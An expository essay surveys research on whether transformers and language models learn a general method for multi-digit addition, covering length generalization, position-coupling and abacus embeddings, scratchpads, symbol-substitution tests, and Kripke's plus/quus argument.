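A good sample of five-digit sums includes every combination of digits and carry that a column can contain, so a network that applies one rule in every column has nothing new to learn when the numbers get longer. But a network that relies on patterns tied to particular sizes would need new ones. It may have a rule for totals near 92, for example, but it can't have learned one for totals near 920,000 from short sums. Testing on longer numbers is therefore the best way to tell whether a network has learned a general method.

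Failure on longer numbers is harder to interpret than success. A longer number has digits in positions that were always empty in training, so the network might be able to add any pair of digits correctly but still match up the wrong ones.

### Random sums can hide a failure on long carries

An early warning came from the Neural GPU, a network that predates large language models. It applies the same layers once for each symbol in the input, so it does more computation on longer sums. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained it on 20-digit numbers and tested it on much longer ones. It got over 99% of random sums right, even though they counted a single wrong digit in a 100-digit number as a failure.

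They then tested sums in which one carry passes through many columns. Most of the networks that added decimal numbers became unreliable when a carry travelled more than about six digits. The random tests had not revealed this because, even with 100-digit numbers, a carry passes through six columns whose digits add up to 9 in only about one random sum in 24,000.

Adding long carries to the training data helped the networks only with carries no longer than those added. They then usually handled a carry of 20 digits, the longest that fits in a 20-digit sum, but not one of 30 digits.

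Price and colleagues also trained 1,121 copies of a decimal network with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. For each copy, they measured how far a carry could travel before the network was wrong more than half the time. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the copies and at least 33 for 5.5%, and the best copy reached 112. A few networks had evidently learned something much closer to a general rule, but they still had a limit. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could carry through a thousand digits would take 200 million attempts.

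### Where is each digit?

Transformers usually get the order of their tokens from position codes. An absolute code gives a token's place in the text, such as twelfth, while a relative code gives the attention layers the distance between two tokens.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in small networks trained only on equations, with numbers of up to five digits. Every network produced all the digits of the answer at once and scored 100% within the training range. The table shows the six-layer transformer's accuracy on longer numbers.

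| Position code | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |

Their explanation is that a network with absolute codes has to learn addition separately for each position, and has learned nothing about the sixth. To check whether carrying was the obstacle, they trained networks to add each column without carries, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Those with absolute codes still failed on longer numbers. When they had any success, they almost always got the five leftmost digits right, the positions covered in training.

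A network with relative codes solved 57% of 20-digit sums, and nearly all its failures had at least three carries, two of them in neighbouring columns. This is weak evidence of a problem with carrying, because almost every random 20-digit sum has three carries and about 98.5% have two neighbouring columns that both carry. A network that failed at random would produce nearly the same pattern. Further carries beyond that point made no difference, which suggests that carrying was not the problem, since a network that struggled to pass carries along should do worse as the runs get longer. Most wrong answers had only a few wrong digits, usually in the two highest places.

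For multiplication, relative codes weren't enough, so Jelassi and colleagues added a few long examples to the training data. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples involved 35-digit numbers, a network trained mainly on five-digit numbers got close to 100% at 35 digits. But it learned only the lengths it was shown. When the extra examples included only even-length numbers, the network could multiply numbers of even length but not odd length, whereas a general method of multiplication would work for both.

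### Giving each column its own position

Writing the units digit first, which helped Lee and colleagues' network learn from fewer examples, also helps with longer numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that it improved accuracy with every position code they tried. The network still has to find the right two digits to add. When the researchers trained networks on numbers of up to ten digits and tested them on eleven, a common error was to pick digits next to the ones that should have been added.

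One remedy is to give all the digits in a column the same position code. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, illustrate this with 653+49=702. They pad the numbers with zeros and write the answer units first, which gives 653+049=2070. They then assign the codes as follows:

| Column | First number | Second number | Answer | Shared position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | – | – | 0 | 5 |
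| Hundreds | 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Tens | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Units | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

The choice of 5 to 8 is arbitrary. Each training sum starts from a random position, so even short sums train the position codes that longer sums use.

With these codes, a single-layer network could add numbers several times longer than those in its training data. Cho and colleagues counted a length as a success if median accuracy over repeated runs was above 95%.

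| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added reliably |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

The last two figures may understate how long the numbers can be, because the position codes allowed no more than 200 digits. The first two are real limits. The random starting positions meant that the later codes were trained too, so a lack of trained codes doesn't explain why a network that could add 70-digit numbers became unreliable beyond that. Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with suitable weights could add vastly longer numbers, so training produced something less general than the design permits. They chose the saved version of each network with the lowest error on 200-digit sums, so the long sums somewhat influenced the results although they weren't in the training data.

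McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently arrived at a similar design. Their "abacus" embeddings number the digits from the start of each number, and because the units are written first, digits with the same place value get the same code. They trained networks on 20 million sums of up to 20 digits. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, accuracy over three runs averaged 92.9% with a standard design and 99.1% when they also fed the input into every layer and ran the data through the same layers more than once. Reusing layers suits column addition, which repeats one step, but the experiment doesn't show that the network used each pass for a column.

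A child learning column addition has to learn both to line up the columns and to add with carrying, but both designs give the network help with the first part. The results are good evidence that a transformer can learn to carry in numbers much longer than those it was trained on. We can learn little from them about Llama or GPT, which learned arithmetic without such codes and, unlike McLeish and colleagues' networks, were trained on ordinary text.

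### Identical training, different results

Zhou and colleagues got over 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums from a network trained on up to 40 digits, but this was the best of ten runs. They wrote the digits in reverse, units first, and marked each column with a letter. Without the reversal, 42+39=81 would become a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. The ten networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All had close to zero training error and perfect accuracy within the training range, but on longer numbers some were nearly perfect and others failed badly. Changing the order of the data also changed the outcome, and a single network's accuracy on long sums rose and fell during training.

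The training sums fit many rules equally well, and small random differences in training determine which one a network learns. A perfect score on short sums therefore can't show whether a network's rule extends to longer ones. How much results vary between training runs also depends on the network's design. McLeish and colleagues report fairly consistent results across runs with the abacus codes.

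Zhou and colleagues examined the errors on 100-digit sums, leaving out two runs that got almost nothing right. Over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Errors were about as common with a carry as without one, so they concluded that carrying wasn't the main obstacle. That may be true of random sums, but these contain too few long carry chains to rule out the weakness that Price and colleagues found.

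### Fine-tuned language models

Barman, Naim and Asher published the most recent experiments of this kind in October 2026. Their paper, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, starts from a philosophical argument that past sums can't settle what "plus" means. They trained existing language models further on 50,000 sums up to a chosen length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs.

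| Model and longest training numbers | Method | In range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Ordinary text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Added number codes | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
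| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | Added number codes | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | Abacus positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie 7B, 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie 7B, 30 digits | Added number codes | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The versions with a special treatment of numbers were near-perfect in range, but GPT-2 trained on ordinary text got only 30% of the short sums right, so Barman and colleagues' description of the models as near-perfect in range doesn't fit it. Because GPT-2 hadn't learned the task, its failure on longer sums adds little evidence about whether learned rules work on longer numbers.

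The Llama result is the clearest. The model's accuracy fell to 0.1% when the numbers went from 15 digits to 16 or 17. If it had a working column procedure and made occasional errors, its accuracy should have dropped only a few percentage points, to near 90%. So whatever produced the right answers up to 15 digits stopped working almost completely with one more digit. The cause could still be something other than the addition. For instance, the model might have learned during the extra training that answers never have more than 16 digits.

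The researchers tried six remedies in all, three of them on addition:

- The column decoder gives the model each number as a single code together with its separate digits, and a new output module writes the answer units first.
- The added number codes supplement the ordinary text with periodic features like those described earlier, and further training targets push the model to represent quantities such as carries.
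- The abacus positions follow the design of McLeish and colleagues.

All three helped, and the abacus positions helped most at three or four extra digits. But 34% is far below the 99% that McLeish and colleagues reported at up to five times the training length. Their networks started from random weights and had 400 times as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show that the abacus design fails in language models.

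Barman and colleagues tested the other three remedies on a different task, saying whether all the numbers in a list are positive. They stated the rule in the prompt, trained networks on the intermediate steps, and changed how attention scores are calculated. Stating the rule helped Llama 3.1 70B on short and medium lists, and training on the steps meant that accuracy collapsed only at longer lengths. Accuracy still collapsed on long enough lists. These tests don't show whether the same would happen with addition.

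They also used probes to test what the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B represented when adding numbers below 1,000. In the version trained on ordinary text, a probe could read the last digit of the first number 87% of the time and the last digit of the second 98% of the time. It could read the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

This result is strange for a model that adds well in range. For longer totals, a simple explanation is that the model writes the highest digits first, so it can leave the last digit until later. But about half of the sums in the probe test have totals below 1,000, which Llama can write as a single token, so it needs the last digit immediately. The digit may have been there in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

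In the version with added number codes, the probe read the sum's last digit correctly 84.8% of the time, but the model got only 0.1% of sums right at three or four extra digits. Barman and colleagues conclude that a readable last digit is not enough for adding longer numbers. They note that their probes don't distinguish trouble representing long numbers from trouble adding them.

### Turning one long sum into many short ones

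All these networks had to give the answer directly. A model that first writes out its steps faces an easier problem, because each step can be a sum it has practised many times. Take 65785+8765:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Column total | Write down | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5+5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 8+6 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7+7 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Thousands | 5+8 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
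| Ten thousands | 6+0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The written digits, read from the bottom up, give 74550. No step is harder than 9+9+1, and a longer number only adds more steps of the same kind. A bag of heuristics that is reliable on small sums would be enough for every step.

Writing also removes two of the limits on a single pass. A transformer runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, so a longer calculation gets more computation. A written carry is also exactly 0 or 1. If the model's internal estimate is slightly off, as in the noise explanation of carry errors, writing the carry down rounds it, so small errors don't accumulate from column to column.

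Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called this written working a "scratchpad". They gave language models with between 2 million and 1 billion weights further training on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. Some models learned to write only the answer, and others to write each column's result and carry first. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad could solve sums of up to eight digits, while those without one failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and those with one improved steadily as they got bigger.

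This was a modest extension of at most two digits, and the training examples spelled out the school method, so the models didn't have to discover it. Each line also repeated the digits still to be added, without the finished ones, so the next pair to add was always the last digit of each number. This makes the digits easy to find but the text very long. Written this way, a ten-digit sum takes about 165 digits and a hundred-digit sum about 15,000. Occasional errors also add up as the number of steps grows.

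Adding long numbers is much easier for a network that doesn't have to find the digits itself. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, trained a two-layer network to take the previous column's total and the next two digits and produce the new total. A separate program feeds in the digits and assembles the answer. The network made no mistakes on more than a thousand sums, with numbers of up to 1,000 digits. But the program handles everything that depends on length. The network sees one column at a time and has only about 2,000 possible inputs, few enough to memorize.

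A network that reads the whole problem needs another way to handle unfamiliar positions. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes two scratchpad formats that let small networks add longer numbers than those in training. One places the digits at random among blank spaces in a field of fixed width, so short training sums already use the positions that longer numbers will fill. As with the abacus codes, the researchers had to design the format around position.

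### Do the written steps produce the answer?

The argument for writing out steps assumes that a model uses what it writes. Barman and colleagues tested this by giving five language models a rule for column addition and asking them to write out every step. At each step, the model applies the rule to its own previous output: it removes the last digit of both numbers, records the new carry, and puts the new answer digit in front of those already found. The researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning so that these models produced no steps other than the ones they wrote out.

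Accuracy fell with length even though the rule was in the prompt. Between 5 and 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 82% to 0%. The rule still seemed to help Qwen3-32B, which at 35 digits got only 26% right when asked for just the answer and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. The other four models did better with one of these two simpler prompts than with the rule, except for one model at one length.

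The steps Qwen3-32B wrote were mostly wrong. It removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, no better than always writing 0 or always writing 1. Its new answer digits were right 14.2% of the time. For 55900+40560, it wrote a 0 as the answer digit at every step, and its final line implied a total of 100000. It then gave the correct answer, 96460. Over all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps.

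Qwen3-32B must therefore have got most of its correct answers some other way. The written steps may still have helped indirectly, since each line repeated the two numbers with one digit fewer, which could have made the columns easier to line up. The rule also came in an unusual format that the models probably hadn't practised, unlike the scratchpads of Nye and colleagues. Written steps may still matter in other cases, but the result means that a correct answer below a column-by-column calculation is weak evidence that the calculation produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was similarly weak evidence that it had carried anything.

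### How well do recent models add long numbers?

When Qwen3-32B answers directly, its accuracy doesn't collapse suddenly as it does in the fine-tuned models. It got 26% of 35-digit sums right, which corresponds to about 96% accuracy per column if errors in different columns are independent. At that rate, it should get about 15% of 50-digit sums right, and it got 13%. Between these lengths, at least, its accuracy falls about as it would if it used a rule that worked equally well in every column, though these figures don't show what the rule is.

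Most of the 2025 models tested for *AI-rithmetic* already made a noticeable number of mistakes on 20-digit numbers. The only one that didn't get markedly worse as the numbers got longer was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which amounts to using a calculator. The scoring was generous, since a response counted as correct if any number in it was the right total. All of these models now have successors, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 add.

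There is less evidence on how much reasoning helps such models with addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models did very well at addition with or without long written reasoning, but poorly at multiplication and division without it. However, its score measures how close an answer is in relative terms, so a 20-digit total with a wrong last digit scores almost perfectly. The reasoning also takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

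*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) more directly compares letting models choose their own method with giving them one. When the researchers asked only for a sum, one formula relating accuracy to length fitted the results of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, but it did not fit those of the larger Gemini Pro at all, whose errors were erratic. The researchers then told the models to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, writing out every step, in instructions that never mentioned addition. The formula then fitted all three models. The researchers suggest that Gemini Pro may use different methods for different lengths when it is free to choose.

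For models like these, it is also uncertain which numbers are longer than any in the training data. Jelassi and colleagues note that numbers of 15 or more digits almost never appear in print, so ordinary text would give a model few examples to learn from. But developers can add any number of generated long sums to the training data, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they did. A good score on 50-digit sums may show that a model has extended a rule it learned on short numbers, or only that it was trained on long ones.

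## Is a set of heuristics different from an algorithm?

If a model adds most 15-digit numbers correctly but almost no 16-digit ones, it is unclear whether to call what it has learned an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues put the phrase "without algorithms" in their title, and people sometimes say that language models add without representing the algorithm. Both phrases rest on the assumption that a set of heuristics can't itself be an algorithm.

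### What it means to represent an algorithm

A system might represent an algorithm by being able to state it, or by having internal steps that carry it out. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe column addition but seems to have added in another way. An adding machine carries out column addition without being able to describe anything.

Barman and colleagues measured a similar gap. They asked Qwen3-32B to turn school word problems into formulas, such as (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* for the income from goods left after two deductions. They then asked it to apply each formula to a matching problem with new quantities. The model wrote the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the researchers extended the scale of the numbers.

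In a weaker sense, representing something only means carrying information about it, so even a stored table represents addition within its range. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise says that memorisation is compatible with representation in this sense, but may not be if representation requires a robust model of the world. The paper also argues that language models do more than use shallow heuristics, and cites a network that first memorised modular sums and later learned a general method. This example is weak support because researchers trained the network only on those sums.

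### The case for a real difference

Column addition is guaranteed to work on numbers of any length if its single-column step is correct for all 200 combinations of two digits and a possible carry. No carry enters the units column, so the step writes the right digit there and passes the right carry to the next column, and the same then holds for every later column. Anyone who has checked the 200 cases therefore knows in advance that column addition will get 4567+5433 right.

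The guarantee that column addition gives the right answer depends on repeating the same step in every column and working from right to left, so that each carry is available for the next column. Llama3-8B's heuristics have no such guarantee. The model gets 97% of sums of numbers up to 300 right, but we can't predict from a list of its neurons which 3% it will get wrong, and a neuron for totals near 150 doesn't help with totals near 15,000.

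*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested whether Gemma 2 2B uses a general method to add numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers chose addition because they expected a model that does it well to have learned general rules. They examined the model's procedure separately for different combinations of digit lengths and concluded that it had not learned such rules.

### The case against

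Some sets of heuristics are guaranteed to give the right answer. For example, the 500 size and last-digit rules described earlier are together correct for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. They are therefore a fixed procedure that works for every input of its kind, if the kind is "two numbers below 100". A model that implements these rules imprecisely will make mistakes, just as a child who has learned column addition will.

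A sudden collapse in accuracy just past some length doesn't prove that a model lacks an algorithm, because every physical adder has an upper limit too. An eight-digit calculator can't add nine-digit numbers, and a 64-bit adder in a computer chip can't hold a total of 2⁶⁴ or more, so on its own it outputs only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴. Engineers still say that these devices use an algorithm.

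People also mix methods. Even column addition relies on remembered sums of single digits. To work out 36+59, many adults would add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, or notice that the answer is a bit below 100 and ends in 5. We would still say they can add. However, most of them could also use column addition on paper for longer numbers, and a model with only heuristics could not.

These objections show that whether something counts as an algorithm depends partly on the range of inputs, but algorithms and heuristics still differ in what it takes to extend that range. To add a digit to a calculator, an engineer adds another copy of the same circuit. Extending the 500 rules to numbers below 1,000 would take 200 size groups instead of 20, and so 40,000 size rules instead of 400. Unlike column addition, these heuristics need a longer description as the numbers grow.

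### Plus and quus

Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68+57. You answer 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

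All your past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because there is always some number larger than any you have added.

The same problem arises for accuracy scores. Suppose one network learns plus and another learns quus, both from most of the 3,249 ordered pairs of numbers below 57. Both score 100% on the held-out pairs, which are new to them but come from the range where the two functions agree. Testing on 68+57 would expose this version of quus, but not one that first differs from addition at 100, or at a million. So accuracy on seen and held-out sums can't by itself show which rule a network follows.

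Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. This problem goes deeper than a shortage of evidence because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic grants that your memory and your arithmetic are perfect. Researchers who study language models usually ask the more ordinary question of what a network will output for the next sum and why.

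Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of your past sums. They correctly point out that success on longer numbers also covers only a finite set of cases. But they are wrong that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse they found on longer numbers. The problem is only that finite data fit both functions, so a network that kept adding correctly would have been just as compatible with it. The collapse is evidence about the models they tested, and it is equally good evidence whether or not Kripke is right.

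### Dispositions, biases and shared practice

One reply to the sceptic is that you meant plus because you were already disposed to answer 125 to 68+57 before anyone asked. This works better for a network than for a person, since its weights are fixed and anyone can run it on that sum. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes Kripke's answer, which is to redefine quaddition to match addition on every pair of numbers small enough for you to have any disposition to add them, and to differ on larger pairs. A network also has a largest input, beyond which it has no disposition to answer.

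Dispositions also include mistakes. If a network's rule is whatever it is disposed to output, a network that always wrongly answers 85 to 36+59 has followed its rule perfectly. But a person who forgets to carry still means addition by "+", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and has got the sum wrong.

Another reply is based on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to learn some rules rather than others that fit the same data. Quus needs an exception that plus doesn't, so a system biased towards simple rules should learn plus. This is a good answer to the practical question of what a network is likely to learn, and researchers can strengthen the bias, as they did with the abacus positions. But the bias in ordinary training can be weak, as the very different results of Zhou and colleagues' ten networks showed. Barman and colleagues add that building in a bias towards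 one rule doesn't give a model a general ability to follow rules.

A related strategy from learning theory is to assume a general rule and abandon that rule if a counterexample turns up, so the learner changes its mind at most once. Barman and colleagues reply that this assumes "+" keeps the same meaning as the numbers grow, which the sceptic disputes.

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, does without a fact inside the speaker. We are entitled to say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours often enough, and a community keeps its use of the word consistent by correcting its members. Barman and colleagues think this fits models poorly, because people are corrected continually while a model under test is compared with a fixed list of answers. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, since developers do retrain models on graded problems. It is harder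 to answer their other objection, that a shared practice settles which answers are correct but not what produces them. A model could therefore meet the community's standard by using heuristics, an algorithm or a calculator.

### What inspecting the mechanism adds

Kripke also considers the reply that he contains a machine whose workings embody addition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Researchers who study a network's internals are looking for something like this machine, and their search helps a great deal with the practical question. A quus network would need some part that detects numbers of 57 or more and overrides the sum, and researchers could find that part and switch it off without testing every pair. If they could show that one mechanism handles every column, checking its 200 cases would cover numbers of any length that the network can process.

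Inspecting the network doesn't show what it is supposed to compute. A part that outputs 5 for large numbers could be a fault in an adder or a working component of a quadder, and the weights would be the same either way. Researchers also label parts after a finite number of tests, so a component they call a carry detector has matched the carry on the sums they tried but might not on others. This is Kripke's problem on a smaller scale, though it is more manageable when a part has few possible inputs.

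### Three workable criteria

Researchers still need a way to decide when to call a network's method an algorithm. The table compares three criteria and shows how each can mislead.

| Criterion | How an algorithm could fail | How heuristics could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers beyond the training range | It runs out of layers or matches up the wrong columns | The test is still close enough for the old rules to work |
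| Internal steps that match the procedure's when researchers intervene | The network uses a different exact procedure | The steps match only on the sums tested |
| The same rule in a new notation | It works only on the digits 0 to 9 | A rule for 6 and 9 gets its input from several notations |

Correct answers on much longer numbers are the hardest results to explain by rules tied to number size. Failures on those numbers are less informative. Barman and colleagues suggest that a model with a real rule should get worse gradually as numbers grow, but a calculator has a rule and still stops working abruptly once numbers are too long for it.

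The most direct criterion is whether the model's internal steps match the algorithm's, and testing this requires intervening on those steps. *Addition in Four Movements* used probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found signals in a consistent order through the layers. The layout of the sum was readable early, the column sums and carries in the middle layers, and the overall result later. This order is expected from column addition, but a probe can detect a carry that the model never uses. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used causal analysis and found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, with different heads for carries of different lengths. Carrying therefore has a causal role, but column addition would use the same step for a carry of any length. Among the systems described so far, the small networks of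 Quirke and colleagues come closest to meeting this criterion, because changing the deciding carry changed only the digit that depended on it.

A model's written steps are easier to check than its internal ones, but they often fail to match, as in Qwen3-32B's written additions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a similar result for visual puzzles, where models that produced the right final grid often got the intermediate steps wrong.

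The notation criterion is weaker than it seems, because neurons that Nikankin and colleagues would label as heuristics also respond to the same calculation in symbols, code and words. A bag of heuristics can therefore work across familiar notations. A harder test would use an unfamiliar notation.

### Replacing the digits with letters

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, built a set of 100,000 sums with numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴. They gave language models the sums in ordinary digits and again with each digit replaced by an arbitrary symbol. In their example prompt, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 36+59=95 becomes ie+vc=cv. The prompt lists the sums of single letters, explains column addition with carrying and works through two examples. They ran each problem ten times on most models.

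| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (with reasoning) | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on remembered patterns of digits, because someone who understood addition could add in any notation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one notation at a time. After training on ordinary digits, it got 97.2% of ordinary sums right and none of the sums written with symbols. After training on symbols, it got 30.7% of symbol sums right, but its score on ordinary sums fell from 83% to zero. The lack of transfer from digits to symbols supports their conclusion. The fall to zero is harder to interpret, since the model may have started answering in letters.

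However, the test measures more than addition. A model has to remember ten new values, find the right entry in a list of 55 sums and keep track of letters that its tokenizer may have joined together. The list gives c+e but not e+c, so even the units column of ie+vc requires reversing an entry. A pocket calculator would fail every one of these problems, even though it uses an algorithm to add. *Semantic Deception* (2025) studies one such complication by placing sums in contexts with increasingly distracting meaning to see whether models can ignore it.

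A breakdown by length in Yan and colleagues' appendix gives this objection some support. The last column of the table below, which is not from their paper, shows how often a model would be right if it followed the column procedure and got each column of digits right 75% of the time. The calculation uses the middle length in each group.

| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary digits | Qwen2.5-7B, new symbols | 75% per column |
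|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.1% | 55.4% | 56% |
| 4–6 | 79.0% | 24.3% | 24% |
| 7–9 | 73.6% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 10–12 | 72.3% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 13–16 | 68.4% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 18–20 | 60.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The match is very close. Qwen's low scores on long symbolic sums are what one would expect from a model that worked column by column and often made mistakes, though this doesn't prove that Qwen worked that way. Yan and colleagues say that a model using a true algorithm should get steadily less accurate as numbers get longer, and that several models break this pattern with ordinary digits but not with symbols. By that standard, the models look more algorithmic with symbols, even though they score worse on them.

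Other results in the appendix complicate this. Qwen's accuracy on the shortest symbolic sums fell from 55.4% to 29.3% when it was asked for an explicit intermediate step. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem isn't just memory or keeping track, although the extra instruction may also have confused the model. In the main results, Qwen2.5-7B also scores only 0.58% on symbolic sums overall, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown unless the prompts or the test sums differed.

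### Swapping the two numbers

Yan and colleagues also tested whether models give the same answer to A+B and B+A. They counted cases in which a model consistently got one order right and the other wrong over ten attempts. With ordinary digits, there were 1,771 such cases for Llama 3.3 70B, 1,086 for Gemma 2 27B and 278 for Qwen2.5-14B. The counts with symbols were much lower (81, 7 and 0), but a case counts only if the model gets one order right, and these models rarely got symbolic sums right.

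Random slips would seldom produce the same one-sided failure ten times, so the order of the numbers clearly affects these models. Yan and colleagues infer that the models have memorised patterns that run in one direction, but an imperfect column procedure could also fail in this way. A transformer reads the two numbers at different positions, so if it represents the carry imprecisely, it can make the same error every time for one order and a different error for the other. The prompt also told the models to think step by step, so the failures may have arisen in the written working. Column addition gives the same total for 36+59 and 59+36 when every step is right, but a slip may be more likely in one order than in the other.
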